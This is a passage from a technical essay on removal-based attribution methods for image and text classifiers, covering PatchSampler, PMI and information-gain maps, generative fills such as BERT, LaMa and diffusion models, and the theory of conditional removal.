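4. Paste each replacement into the photograph, run the classifier, and average the eight predictions.
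5. Calculate the PMI and the information gain of the patch.
6. Repeat this for every patch position, then give each pixel the average score of all the patches that contain it.

The average in step 4 estimates the prediction without the patch:

$$p(y \mid x_{\setminus r}) \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} p\big(y \mid x_{\setminus r}, \tilde{x}_r^{(n)}\big).$$

The first score in step 5 applies to one chosen class $y$ and is the familiar log ratio, $\mathrm{PMI}(y; x_r \mid x_{\setminus r}) = \log_2\left[\,p(y \mid x)\,/\,p(y \mid x_{\setminus r})\,\right]$. The second score, information gain, is the expectation of PMI over all classes under the original prediction, as writing out the Kullback–Leibler divergence shows:

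$$
\begin{aligned}
D\big(p(Y \mid x)\,\|\,p(Y \mid x_{\setminus r})\big)
&= \sum_y p(y \mid x)\,\log_2 \frac{p(y \mid x)}{p(y \mid x_{\setminus r})} \\
&= \sum_y p(y \mid x)\;\mathrm{PMI}(y; x_r \mid x_{\setminus r}) \\
&= \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p(Y \mid x)}\big[\mathrm{PMI}(y; x_r \mid x_{\setminus r})\big].
\end{aligned}
$$

The same holds for the finished maps, because step 6 only takes averages. The information gain map is the sum of the PMI maps for all classes, each multiplied by the original probability of its class. It takes hardly any extra computation, because one run of the classifier returns the probabilities of all classes.

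Suppose a three-class classifier is given a small picture of a gull, and the patch contains the beak. With the original patch in place, the probabilities for gull, kite and aeroplane are (0.80, 0.15, 0.05). Four of the eight replacements for the patch contain a beak, and the classifier returns (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) for each. The other four contain only sky, and it returns (0.1, 0.4, 0.5) for each. The average of the eight predictions is (0.40, 0.30, 0.30).

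| Class | With patch | Without patch | PMI (bits) | Weighted by original probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gull | 0.80 | 0.40 | +1.00 | +0.80 |
| Kite | 0.15 | 0.30 | −1.00 | −0.15 |
| Aeroplane | 0.05 | 0.30 | −2.58 | −0.13 |

The last column adds up to an information gain of 0.52 bits. The beak is stronger evidence against "aeroplane" than it is for "gull", but the evidence against "aeroplane" has little effect on the total because the classifier gives that class a low probability once the beak is visible.

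The method averages the predictions before taking the logarithm. If it scored each replacement separately, "gull" would get 0.19 bits for every beak and 3 bits for every piece of sky, or 1.6 bits on average instead of 1. Drawing only one replacement per patch would give the same expected score of 1.6 bits. Small samples therefore tend to make PMI too high, and the excess shrinks as $N$ grows.

Yi and colleagues found that maps made with few samples looked the same as maps made with 1,024, and that even two samples gave almost the same result as eight. The overlap between patches probably explains much of this similarity. If the patch moves one pixel at a time, a pixel away from the border belongs to 64 patches, so at $N = 8$ its score depends on 512 replacements. The overlap averages out random noise but not the upward bias.

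It also makes the method slow. VGG19, the classifier in most of the experiments, takes images of 224 by 224 pixels as input. An 8-by-8 patch has 47,089 possible positions in each image, so trying eight replacements at every position takes about 377,000 runs of the classifier. Yi and colleagues report that a pair of maps takes just under thirty minutes on one GeForce GTX 1080 Ti, a consumer graphics card of the time. They estimate that moving the patch in larger steps could reduce this to a couple of minutes.

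### What the logarithm changes

The PMI formula already existed as a version of prediction difference analysis that subtracts the logarithms of the two probabilities. Gu and Tresp (2019) list this version, with the unit "bit", in *Contextual Prediction Difference Analysis for Explaining Individual Image Classifications*. Yi and colleagues mainly added PatchSampler and the information gain map.

For a single class, simple subtraction, PMI and the weight of evidence rank the patches of a picture in the same order. This is because the original probability is the same for every patch, and all three measures increase as the probability without the patch decreases. In the ptarmigan photograph, PMI gave 1.2 bits for the bird and 1.5 for the background, and the weight of evidence gives 1.7 and 2.0. Both rank the background above the bird, and correcting that ranking required different replacement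 pixels rather than a different formula.

The formulas differ in scale, most of all when the classifier is nearly certain. The weight of evidence for a class is its PMI minus the PMI of "any other class". If removing a patch lowers the probability from 0.999 to 0.99, the PMI is only 0.013 bits. But the combined probability of all other classes rises tenfold, so the weight of evidence is 3.3 bits.

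PMI also can't be far below zero when the classifier is confident in the class. Since $p(y \mid x_{\setminus r})$ cannot exceed 1, PMI cannot be lower than $\log_2 p(y \mid x)$. Yi and colleagues show maps for a photograph that VGG19 labelled "dowitcher", a wading bird, with a probability of 0.999. No patch in that picture can have a PMI below −0.0014 bits for "dowitcher". Evidence against the top class therefore appears mainly in pictures that the classifier was unsure about.

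Yi and colleagues prefer PMI to the weight of evidence because they treat the prediction as a distribution over all classes, which lets them average over classes to obtain the information gain. The weight of evidence tests one class against all the others.

### What the maps showed about VGG19

Some of their most instructive maps are of images that VGG19 misclassified. It labelled a photograph of a parachute "balloon". In the PMI map for that class, the orange fabric counted as evidence for a balloon and the ropes as evidence against one. VGG19 also labelled an ox "hartebeest" (an African antelope). The horns had a negative PMI for "ox" and a positive one for "hartebeest". Yi and colleagues attribute this to the training data, in which all hartebeests have horns but some oxen don't.

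In the maps for two competing classes, regions that support one class can count against the other. In an underwater photograph, the diver supported "scuba diver" and counted against "coral reef", while the reef did the opposite. For closely related classes, though, the same region can support both.

The information gain map is most useful when no class dominates. For one photograph, VGG19 gave "bassoon" a probability of 0.08 and "stethoscope" and "horn" 0.07 each. A PMI map for "bassoon" would explain a label barely more probable than the other two. The information gain map was brightest on the stethoscope, which suggests that this region influenced the overall prediction most.

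To check that the negative scores are valid, Yi and colleagues gradually removed the regions with negative PMI from 4,500 ImageNet test pictures. The average probability of the top class rose, though the paper shows the amount only in a chart. This is a fairly modest test, because a patch gets a negative score precisely when replacing it raises the probability. But the scores come from removing one patch at a time, and the experiment shows that the probability also rises, on average, when many patches are removed together.

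In pictures of the class "swing", the person on the swing received higher scores than the swing itself. Yi and colleagues found that most of the training pictures for this class show somebody sitting on the swing. It is plausible that VGG19 learned from them to associate the person with the class, and one could test this further by showing the classifier empty swings.

They tested the second finding more directly. In several pictures that VGG19 had labelled "Band Aid", the red lettering "BAND-AID" scored highest. Similar lettering is common in the training pictures of that class. When the researchers erased the letters one by one, the probability of the label fell significantly after only a couple were gone. The paper shows this drop only in a chart. Pictures of police vans marked "POLICE" gave similar maps. The letter experiment is better evidence than the maps alone because the researchers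 changed the lettering that the maps had highlighted and measured the effect without PatchSampler's random replacements.

### Deletion tests and randomised networks

Individual maps can be unrepresentative, so Yi and colleagues also ran the deletion test on 4,500 randomly chosen ImageNet test pictures. They compared their maps with those of other removal methods and of mask-based methods, which search for a region that covers the relevant part of a picture. The PMI map had the smallest average area under the curve, which is the best result on this test. The information gain map also did well, even though it isn't designed to explain the top class specifically. These averages also appear only in charts, so the size of the advantage is hard to state. For one illustrated picture, the area was 0.002 for the new method and 0.007 for the method it was compared with.

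Part of this comparison seems inconsistent with their own advice. They write that it makes no sense to rank maps made to answer different questions, and they mention FIDO, a mask-based method that looks for the smallest region sufficient to keep the classification. PMI instead measures the effect of losing one patch. The comparison with the grey square and with prediction difference analysis is fairer, since those methods also measure that effect.

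In a second experiment, Yi and colleagues kept their scoring method and varied only the fill, which is the part that matters most here. They compared PatchSampler, Gaussian samples, the average colour of the patch, noise and black, and PatchSampler produced the smallest deletion areas. The deletion test uses only the ranking of the pixels, and for a single class, PMI and the weight of evidence rank the patches in the same order. The advantage over prediction difference analysis therefore probably comes from the replacement pixels and has little to do with the new formula. The deletion test also removes pixels, so it can have the same problem that PatchSampler is meant to solve.

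The PMI and information gain maps also passed two "sanity checks" from Adebayo and colleagues, which test whether an attribution map depends on what the classifier has learned.

- For the first check, the researchers replaced VGG19's trained weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the input. The maps grew less and less like the originals, and the correlation with them ended close to zero. With every layer randomised, the information gain map showed no informative pixels anywhere.
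- For the second, they retrained VGG19 on ImageNet pictures with random labels. The new maps for a picture of an ostrich were again almost uncorrelated with the originals.

Some older gradient-based methods fail these checks because their maps largely reproduce the edges of the picture. A removal method can hardly fail in that way, because its scores come from the classifier's outputs. If a randomised network's output barely changes from one picture to the next, every patch will score near zero. Replacing patches with a grey square would probably pass for the same reason. Passing the checks shows that the maps depend on the trained classifier, but it is no evidence that PatchSampler's pictures are realistic enough.

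### Which patches get too little credit?

A patch scores highly only if it is relevant to the class and hard to predict from its surroundings. If PatchSampler reproduced a patch perfectly every time, each filled picture would be identical to the original, so the prediction would not change. Both PMI and information gain would then be zero, even if the classifier relied heavily on those pixels.

Suppose a classifier labels a picture "seaside" solely because of the colour of one patch of blue sky. PatchSampler replaces the patch with the same blue, so the label stays the same and the patch scores zero. Replacing it with a grey square would have revealed the dependence.

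Zintgraf and colleagues regard the low scores of predictable pixels as an advantage, because such pixels are redundant given their neighbours. They expected better generative models to lower these scores further. A score of zero for the sky is fine for someone who wants to know what a patch adds to the rest of the picture, but it misleads someone who wants to know which pixels the classifier uses. Removing patches instead of single pixels reduces this problem, since a whole patch is harder to predict. Yi and colleagues found that larger patches made the maps of the dowitcher photograph easier to read, with the high scores on the bird's beak and face.

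A different error arises because PatchSampler receives only 512 of the picture's roughly 50,000 pixels, while the formulas require replacements that are probable given the whole remaining picture. If a car is photographed from the front and one headlight is missing, the other headlight shows what belongs in the hole, but it is too far away for PatchSampler to use. If the nearby pixels are all paintwork, the sampler may fill the hole with more paintwork. The patch then fits its immediate surroundings, but the car as a whole looks unlike any in the training data. The headlight also gets a higher score than exact conditional removal would give it.

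The most serious omission is redundant evidence, which gets no credit from a method that removes one patch at a time. Gu and Tresp show this for prediction difference analysis with a classifier that outputs $\max(x_1, x_2, x_3)$. For the input $(1, 1, 0)$, the output is 1 and stays 1 when any single value is removed, so all three scores are zero, although the first two values clearly support the prediction.

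They found the same effect, which they call saturation, in real networks. They took a photograph of two zebras, removed a zebra's head in one copy and parts of the body in two others, and gave the pictures to five well-known classifiers. AlexNet's probability for "zebra" stayed at 0.9999 throughout. Without the head, VGG16's fell from 0.9999 to 0.9995 and DenseNet's from 0.9805 to 0.9711. They reached the same conclusion when they filled the gaps with noise. By Yi and colleagues' measure, the head would have a PMI of about 0.0006 bits for VGG16 and 0.014 bits for DenseNet.

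Gu and Tresp subtracted probabilities, which makes saturation look especially strong. With the weight of evidence, the head would score more than 1.5 bits for VGG16, because removing it makes the small probability of the other classes several times larger. But the choice of scale can't fully explain saturation, which persisted in some networks, including ResNet, when Gu and Tresp compared logits instead of probabilities.

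The problem is probably worse with small patches. An 8-by-8 patch covers about 0.13% of a VGG19 input, so most objects span many patches, and removing one patch leaves nearly all of the object visible.

For the same reason, the scores of separate patches don't add up to the information in a larger region. For two patches, the correct sum is

$$\log_2 \frac{p(y \mid x)}{p(y \mid x_{\setminus \{1,2\}})} = \log_2 \frac{p(y \mid x)}{p(y \mid x_{\setminus 1})} + \log_2 \frac{p(y \mid x_{\setminus 1})}{p(y \mid x_{\setminus \{1,2\}})}.$$

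The first term on the right is the PMI of patch 1. The second is the contribution of patch 2 after patch 1 is removed, whereas Yi and colleagues always score patch 2 with patch 1 still in place. If the probability of a class is 0.8 with both patches present or only one missing, and 0.1 with both missing, the two patches together provide 3 bits, but each has a score of zero.

Shapley values would divide the 3 bits evenly, but they require many more runs of the classifier. Gu and Tresp propose a method that needs less computation. It runs the classifier on each patch alone and credits the difference from the original prediction to all the other patches in equal shares. For the input $(1, 1, 0)$, this gives the desired scores of 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The method is also hundreds of times faster than prediction difference analysis.

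Some algebra shows that their method ranks patches by the classifier's prediction for each patch alone. They enlarge each patch to the size of a full picture before classifying it, and they warn that this works best with classifiers that tolerate changes of scale. An enlarged patch may itself be an unseen input. The method also has the opposite weakness. If a classifier predicts "gull" only when both the beak and the feet are present, neither patch alone produces that prediction, so neither scores higher than a patch of sky.

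## Does a better generative model solve the problem?

PatchSampler's fills look more natural than grey squares or Gaussian samples, and the maps made with them do better on the deletion test, so the remaining errors might disappear as generative models improve. Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018) had already called a classifier's behaviour on out-of-distribution inputs "ill-defined" in *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, two years before Yi and colleagues. They expected their explanations to improve along with the model that filled the gaps. Generative models have become far better since then, but the gains for attribution have been uneven, partly because conditional removal requires more than realism.

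The fills must be plausible given the rest of the image, and they must also occur in the right proportions. In the earlier example of the gull's beak, half the fills contained a beak and half only sky, which gave the patch a PMI of 1 bit. The patch would get 0.19 bits from a model that always paints a beak and 3 bits from one that always paints sky, however realistic the beak or sky looked.

### FIDO and the single fill

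Chang and colleagues' method, FIDO, looks for the smallest part of a picture that preserves the classification when a generative model repaints everything else. Each pixel $u$ has a probability $\theta_u$ of staying in the picture, which starts at 0.5. FIDO draws random masks from these probabilities, fills the gaps, runs the classifier and adjusts the probabilities to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_{m \sim \theta}\left[-s(y \mid x_m, \hat{x}) + \lambda \sum_u m_u\right].$$

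Here $m_u$ is 1 if pixel $u$ is kept and 0 if it is removed, $x_m$ is the part that is kept, $\hat{x}$ is the fill, $s$ is the log odds of class $y$, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for keeping a pixel. The final probabilities are the attribution map. Because FIDO adjusts all pixels together, it can find distant regions that matter jointly, unlike a method that scores one patch at a time. It takes about one minute per picture, compared with just under thirty minutes for Yi and colleagues' method.

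Chang and colleagues also tried the reverse search, for the smallest region whose replacement destroys the classification. This search produced maps with more artefacts. The researchers suspect this goal is too easy to meet, since any change that makes the picture resemble one of the 999 other ImageNet classes is enough, whether or not it affects the object.

The choice of fill made a large difference. Chang and colleagues cropped each picture to the smallest box around the highlighted region, enlarged the crop and ran the classifier on it. Their saliency metric is the logarithm of the crop's area minus the logarithm of the class probability, so a low value means that a small crop is enough for the classifier. On 50,000 ImageNet pictures, FIDO scored 0.84 with the average colour as its fill, 0.77 with blur and −0.02 with CA-GAN, an inpainting network, which fills holes in a picture with plausible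 content. On a test of whether the maps outline the whole object, however, FIDO with CA-GAN had an error rate of 57%, worse than the 47% for a fixed box in the middle of the picture. FIDO is designed to highlight as little as possible, so this result is less damaging than it looks.

CA-GAN uses the whole remaining picture, whereas PatchSampler uses only the area around the hole. But as Yi and colleagues object, CA-GAN is deterministic, so it always fills the same hole in the same picture the same way. FIDO's random masks add some variety, since the fill for a pixel changes with the pixels missing around it, but this variety doesn't measure how uncertain the missing content is.

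Yi and colleagues replaced PatchSampler with CA-GAN, and the deletion areas rose slightly. They attribute this to CA-GAN's lack of sampling. That is plausible, but the two networks also differ in design and in how much of the image they use.

### Averaging over words

The four researchers who developed PatchSampler also applied the idea to text. In *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*, Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020) replace one word at a time with the words that could plausibly stand in its place. BERT, which can guess masked words, supplies the probabilities. If $V$ is BERT's vocabulary, the prediction without word $i$ is

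$$p(y \mid x_{\setminus i}) = \sum_{\tilde{x}_i \in V} p(\tilde{x}_i \mid x_{\setminus i})\; p(y \mid x_{\setminus i}, \tilde{x}_i).$$

The first factor comes from BERT and the second from the classifier under study. The score of the word is its weight of evidence.

Since the vocabulary is finite, the method can calculate the average directly instead of sampling. But BERT's vocabulary has 30,522 entries, and the full sum requires running the classifier once for each entry. Kim and colleagues therefore drop every candidate with a probability below $10^{-5}$ and rescale the remaining probabilities to sum to 1. The resulting scores have a correlation of 0.9999 with those from the full sum, but 791 candidates per word remain on average, so a twenty-word sentence still needs nearly 16,000 runs.

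Their example is the sentence "It's also, clearly, great fun", which a film-review classifier labels positive with a probability of 0.979. Replacing the second comma with the padding token lowers the probability to 0.890. The comma's weight of evidence for a positive review would then be 2.5 bits, which is absurd. BERT assigns "a" a probability of 0.009 as the replacement, and the classifier then returns 0.977. It assigns "not" a probability of 0.002, and the classifier then returns 0.457. If BERT assigns the remaining probability to the comma itself, the average prediction is 0.978 and the comma's score falls to 0.07 bits.

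Kim and colleagues tested the scores with a version of the deletion test that replaces words with BERT's suggestions. The test stops at 20% of the words because BERT's suggestions get worse when too much of the sentence is missing. Their method did modestly better than the two alternatives. Over 700 sentences, its average area under the curve (lower is better) was 0.4972, compared with 0.5284 for scores based on the padding token (which they call zero erasure) and 0.5170 for scores based on the token for unknown words.

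They also used a dataset in which people had rated the sentiment of individual words. Over 500 explanations, neutral words scored 0.053 on average with BERT's replacements and 0.175 with the padding token. This fits their claim that padding inflates the scores of unimportant words, but the comparison would be fairer if it accounted for the overall size of the scores, because *Double Trouble* (Pham, Bui and colleagues, 2021) found that BERT's replacements make scores smaller in general.

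### A test that favours its own filler

Pham and colleagues reproduced the advantage over the padding and unknown-word tokens, then added the simplest alternative, which is to delete the word and join the text on either side. They ran two versions of the test, one that deletes the highest-scored words and one that replaces them with BERT's suggestions. The table shows the areas under the curve, where lower is better, for film reviews and for a task about the logical relation between two sentences.

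| Task | How the test removes words | Scores from BERT's replacements | Scores from deleting the word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Deletion | 0.473 | 0.424 |
| Film reviews | BERT | 0.492 | 0.507 |
| Sentence pairs | Deletion | 0.391 | 0.251 |
| Sentence pairs | BERT | 0.282 | 0.333 |

Each method scores best when the test removes words the same way the method does. The areas Kim and colleagues reported are therefore weak evidence that BERT's replacements give better attributions. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that a test with CA-GAN fills may similarly favour FIDO with CA-GAN, though they note that two other generative fills also beat blur and random colours on that test.

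On four other kinds of evaluation, including agreement with words that people had marked as important, Pham and colleagues found no evidence that BERT's replacements were better than deletion. One reason is that deleting a single word lowered the classifiers' accuracy by only 1 to 5 percentage points on three tasks, which left little room for a better replacement to help.

LIME, which removes about half the words at once, lowered accuracy by 16 to 26 points. With LIME, BERT's replacements helped slightly but consistently on tests that retrain the classifier on the altered text, but they did not improve agreement with the human markings. The benefit of a generative model seems to depend on how much of the input is missing.

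### Predictable words get no credit

The other reason is more fundamental, because a better language model would not remove it. BERT's candidates include the original word. If BERT gives that word a probability of $1-\varepsilon$, the average prediction is

$$p(y \mid x_{\setminus i}) = (1-\varepsilon)\,p(y \mid x) + \varepsilon\, q,$$

where $q$ is the average prediction over all other candidates. Since $q$ cannot be negative, the word's PMI for class $y$ cannot exceed $\log_2\left[1/(1-\varepsilon)\right]$. This limit holds for every possible classifier.

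In the sentence "A group of people prepare hot air balloons for takeoff", BERT assigns "hot" a probability of 0.9997 given the other words. The PMI of "hot" therefore cannot exceed 0.0004 bits, even if the classifier responds only to that word. Pham and colleagues use the weight of evidence, which has no such fixed limit, but in practice the result is similar. When they replaced the classifier's final layer with random numbers, the scores of "hot", "air" and "balloons" stayed close to zero in all three runs.

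BERT often predicts the original word with high probability. Its top prediction was the original word in 49% to 65% of cases across the three tasks, and its average probability for those correct predictions was above 0.8. If the method left the original word out of the average, it would have to use words to which BERT assigns almost no probability, which would bring back the problem of unseen inputs.

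Photographs have the same problem, as with the blue sky that PatchSampler repaints, and better generative models extend it to more words and pixels.

### The filler that restored the rose hips

Lindl, Chaves and Garreau encountered the problem with whole objects in *Inpainting Insights* (2026). Their method, LILI, is a version of LIME that makes about 1,000 altered copies of each picture. LIME normally fills each removed region, an irregular group of similar pixels, with its average colour, but LILI fills it using an inpainting network called LaMa.

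In one photograph, the removed area covered three rose hips, but LaMa painted them back in because the automatic segmentation had left thin slivers of the fruit outside the hole. This fill was correct as conditional removal, since the remaining pixels implied rose hips, but it does not show what the classifier does without them. Widening each hole by a few pixels covers the slivers, and with an extra 8 pixels LaMa painted background instead. The score then applies to the object together with a strip of its surroundings.

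Lindl and colleagues measured realism with the Fréchet Inception distance, on which lower values are better. LaMa's fills scored 6.7, average colours 30.5 and an older inpainting network called DeepFill 56.5, so a generative fill can be less realistic than a flat colour. The distance does not measure whether the object is gone, so a filler that perfectly restored every removed object would still get an excellent score.

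The explanations improved much less than the realism did. On 100 pictures, LILI's average saliency metric was −1.82 with holes widened by 3 pixels, compared with −1.63 for LIME. (These values aren't comparable with those for FIDO, because Lindl and colleagues took the best result over many crops of each picture.) Widening the holes by 8 pixels gave −1.69, hardly better than LIME. LILI's rankings of the regions also varied a little more between runs, with an agreement of 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.89 for LIME. LILI took about 12 seconds per explanation on a modern graphics card, and LIME took about 4.

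### What diffusion models add

Diffusion models, which produce pictures by removing noise step by step, make more realistic fills than LaMa. Lindl and colleagues decided against them because they require too much computation. At one second per fill, a diffusion model would take more than four days to make the roughly 377,000 fills in one of Yi and colleagues' full maps.

One way to reduce the computation is to use the diffusion model only to check finished attribution maps. Cohen, Chefer and Wolf (2025), in *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods*, estimate that this takes 10 rounds of inpainting, compared with at least 300 for computing an attribution. They repaint the highest-scored patches with Stable Diffusion, a model guided by a text prompt. The model fails to depict some of ImageNet's finer categories, so they had to leave those out. When more than half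 the picture was missing, it often added a new object of the requested class.

Using a diffusion model doesn't necessarily mean filling gaps with plausible content. Chen, Li and colleagues, in *Diffusion Models for Attribution* (2025), add Gaussian noise to each pixel instead. They train a network to use as much noise as possible while the classifier still recognises the picture, so important pixels get little noise and unimportant ones get a lot. A second network learns to estimate the noise, and its errors determine how much information each pixel retains:

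$$A_i = \frac{1}{2}\int_0^{\gamma_i} \mathrm{mmse}_i(\gamma)\,d\gamma.$$

Here $\gamma_i$ is pixel $i$'s final signal-to-noise ratio, and $\mathrm{mmse}_i(\gamma)$ is the smallest average squared error any estimator could achieve when recovering the pixel at ratio $\gamma$.

To evaluate their method, Chen, Li and colleagues started from pure noise and restored the original pixel values in order of their scores until the classifier reached a set confidence, such as 90%. On 1,000 ImageNet pictures, their method needed 2.5% of the values, while the best competing method needed 13.2%. They give no running time, although their method trains two networks for each picture it explains.

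The result is impressive as compression, but it doesn't address the objection about unseen inputs. A picture that is 97.5% noise is very unlike a photograph, and so are the noisy pictures the classifier receives while the method computes its scores. The test also resembles the method's own training, which may give it the same kind of advantage that Pham and colleagues found in text.

### Relying on a second model

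Every generative fill makes the score depend on two models, the classifier and the filler. Kim and colleagues showed this by training only the filler, BERT, further on film reviews. The score of "film" in one review fell from 0.256 to 0.007, and that of "movie" from 0.631 to 0.321. They regard the new scores as more accurate, because neither word expresses a sentiment. But the classifier was the same, and BERT had presumably learned that "film" is easy to guess in a film review.

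The filler may also have learned patterns that the classifier hasn't. BERT has learned that "air balloons" usually follows "hot", but a sentiment classifier may not have. LaMa was trained on images of scenes and celebrity faces, while the classifier that Lindl and colleagues explained was trained on ImageNet, so a fill that is typical of LaMa's training data may be unusual for the classifier. This objection applies less to PatchSampler, because it was trained on the classifier's training images.

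Yi and colleagues anticipate the complaint that they explain one black box with another. They reply that anyone can inspect PatchSampler's samples and understand how they affect the scores. This is a good answer for obvious faults, since a person would notice a speckled patch or a rose hip that had come back. Wrong proportions are much harder to see. If only one of eight fills contains a beak when four should, all eight can still look reasonable, but the average prediction for "gull" in the earlier example falls from 0.4 to 0.175 and the score rises from 1 bit to 2.2. A person also can't look at more than a tiny share of the fills behind a full map.

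Several plausible edits can also be implausible together. If a text mentions New York and a method masks both words of the name, separate guesses could produce "Los York" or "New Angeles". Kim and colleagues avoid this by filling the gaps in sequence:

$$p(\tilde{x}_i, \tilde{x}_j \mid x_{\setminus \{i,j\}}) = p(\tilde{x}_j \mid x_{\setminus \{i,j\}})\; p(\tilde{x}_i \mid x_{\setminus \{i,j\}}, \tilde{x}_j).$$

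The second guess now depends on the first. But with 791 candidates for each word, two gaps have about 626,000 combinations, and Shapley values require predictions with half the words missing. When Pham and colleagues combined BERT with LIME, they therefore used only BERT's most likely word for each gap. This lost the average over candidates that distinguishes conditional removal from a single fill.

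With autoregressive language models, the model under study can do the filling itself. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) compares the probability of a response given the full prompt with its probability when one prompt token could be anything in the vocabulary. Both can be calculated from the model's own next-token probabilities. By Bayes' rule, the weight of a candidate token $v$ at position $i$ is

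$$p(v \mid x_{\setminus i}) \propto p(v \mid x_{<i})\; p(x_{>i} \mid x_{<i}, v),$$

where $x_{<i}$ is the text before the gap and $x_{>i}$ the rest of the prompt. This removes the dependence on a second model's knowledge, but predictable tokens still get almost no credit, and an exact calculation requires running the model on every candidate.

Many researchers still use substitutes that take less computation than a generative model. *Tracing the Evidence* blurs regions of the image when it tests attributions for image-and-text models. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) replaces words with a mask token and asserts that this introduces no out-of-distribution artefacts. That claim needs evidence for each model, since *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* finds a learned representation of absence only in a model trained with masks.

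### Attribution without synthetic inputs

Li and Ting (2025), in *Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier*, reject altered inputs altogether. By their definition, an attribution is valid only if it comes from an unmodified dataset that represents the training distribution. This rules out the usual ways of estimating Shapley values, which mix features from different examples.

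Their method, DFAX, first records the classifier's predicted class for every example in a dataset. To explain an input $x^*$ with predicted class $y^*$, it takes one feature $s$ at a time and calculates

$$I(x^*, s) = p^s(x^* \mid y^*) - p^s(x^* \mid \text{all other classes}).$$

Each term measures how common values close to $x^*_s$ are among the examples in that group. If 60% of the birds that a classifier labels as gulls have about the same wingspan as this one, but only 10% of the other birds do, the wingspan scores roughly 0.5. The actual method gives nearby values more weight than distant ones instead of using a sharp cut-off. DFAX is very fast because it never runs the classifier again once the predictions are saved.

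Li and Ting tested DFAX on ten datasets of tables, text and small images. Its average deletion area was 0.32, compared with 0.46 for the best existing method and 0.57 for random scores. In a dataset of breast tumour samples, they kept the 157 highest-scoring genes for each cell and replaced the other 157 with random values. The classifier's prediction stayed the same for 95.6% of the cells, compared with 79.5% when they used the best competing method to choose the genes.

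However, both tests replace features with random values, so they measure the classifier's behaviour on inputs that Li and Ting's definition excludes. Li and Ting defend this by distinguishing how a method builds an explanation from how researchers evaluate it. The distinction is fair, but if the classifier's output on such inputs is irrelevant to an explanation, it is unclear why that output should decide which explanation is best.

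DFAX also gives up a good deal to avoid synthetic inputs, because it scores each feature separately and so misses interactions. Take a classifier that answers "yes" when two binary features are equal, and a dataset in which all four combinations are equally common. The first feature is 1 in half of the "yes" examples and half of the "no" examples, and the same is true of the second. Both features therefore score zero, although the answer depends entirely on them. Li and Ting leave scoring groups of features to future work.

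Photographs are difficult for the same reason. The test images were centred digits and items of clothing, where a pixel in a given position has a fairly stable meaning. A gull can appear anywhere in a photograph, so the colour of a single pixel reveals little about the class.

More importantly, DFAX gives up the ability to detect whether the classifier uses a feature. If all gulls in the data have webbed feet and no other birds do, the feet get a high score even when the classifier uses only the beak. Two classifiers that predict the same classes on the dataset get identical scores, however differently they work. Li and Ting mention that one can even replace the predictions with the true labels and explain the data without any classifier. Their digit classifier was right 99% of the time, so its predictions and the true labels would give almost the same scores.

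## Do the bits describe the data or the model?

Better fills bring a method closer to conditional removal, but they can't show whether conditional removal is the right goal. Researchers have mostly debated this using tables of data, whose columns they call features, because the competing scores are easier to calculate for tables than for photographs.

Suppose the data has two features, $x_1$ and $x_2$. Each is a bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the two agree 90% of the time. The pairs (0,0) and (1,1) then each make up 45% of the data, and the mixed pairs 5% each. A model ignores $x_2$ and gives class $y$ a probability of 0.95 if $x_1 = 1$ and 0.05 if $x_1 = 0$. For the input (1,1), the model predicts 0.95, and the PMI of $x_1$ depends on how one removes $x_1$.

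| Removal of $x_1$ | What the model receives | Prediction without $x_1$ | Score of $x_1$ (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | (1,1) with weight 0.9, (0,1) with weight 0.1 | 0.86 | 0.14 |
| Marginal | (1,1) and (0,1) with weight 0.5 each | 0.50 | 0.93 |
| Zero fill | (0,1) | 0.05 | 4.25 |

All three scores are calculated correctly for the same model and input, yet the largest is about thirty times the smallest. Removing $x_2$ changes nothing under any of the three procedures, so its score is zero.

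### The only consistent extension

Covert and colleagues give a mathematical argument for the first row of the table. A removal method in effect extends a classifier to incomplete inputs. Let $F(x_S)$ be the classifier's prediction when only the parts in the set $S$ are known. Covert and colleagues call the extension consistent with a distribution $q$ of inputs if all these predictions together obey the laws of probability, so that the probabilities of separate events add up and conditional probabilities follow Bayes' rule. They prove that each $q$ allows exactly one consistent extension:

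$$F(x_S) = \mathbb{E}_{q(X_{\bar S} \mid x_S)}\left[\,f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\,\right],$$

where $\bar S$ is the set of missing parts. If $q$ is the training distribution, this is conditional removal.

Among 1,000 inputs from the two-bit distribution, about 500 have $x_2 = 1$, of which about 450 have $x_1 = 1$ and 50 have $x_1 = 0$. The model's probabilities imply that $450 \times 0.95 + 50 \times 0.05 = 430$ of these 500 inputs, or 86%, belong to class $y$. Anyone who accepts the distribution and the model's predictions on complete inputs would therefore contradict themselves by putting the probability of $y$ given $x_2 = 1$ at 50% or 5%.

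Marginal removal is consistent with the training distribution only if the features are independent. Fixed-value removal is consistent with a distribution that gives all its probability to the fixed values. For zero fill in the example, the only possible input would be (0,0), so (1,1) could never occur. The original removal rule of TreeSHAP, a popular method for decision trees, isn't consistent with any distribution.

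Covert and colleagues also find some support for conditional removal in psychology. When people imagine how a bad outcome could have been avoided, they tend to undo its surprising aspects rather than its ordinary ones, a bias that Kahneman and Tversky named the downhill rule. Conditional removal likewise gives more weight to plausible alternatives. This similarity suggests people may find conditional scores natural, but it isn't evidence that the scores are right.

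Covert and colleagues point out that consistent predictions can still be wrong. The theorem also applies only if we want $F(x_S)$ to be the probability of the class given the known parts. An engineer who wants to know how the output changes when someone overwrites an input isn't asking for a conditional probability, and can reject that premise without contradiction.

### When the scores measure information

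For the scores to measure information about the true class, the model must also be optimal, meaning that $f(x)$ equals the true probability $p(y \mid x)$ for every input. Averaging these probabilities over the conditional distribution of the missing parts gives $F(x_S) = p(y \mid x_S)$, and therefore

$$\log_2 F(x_S) = \mathrm{PMI}(x_S; y) + \log_2 p(y).$$

The last term doesn't depend on $S$, so it cancels when comparing two sets of parts. The log ratio with and without part $i$ is then the true PMI of that part for class $y$, given the rest of the input. Information gain and mutual information are averages of PMI, so they are also the true ones. Covert and colleagues use this to connect many methods that look unrelated. The methods measure different outputs of the model, such as its penalty on one example or on the whole dataset, and each corresponds to one of these quantities.

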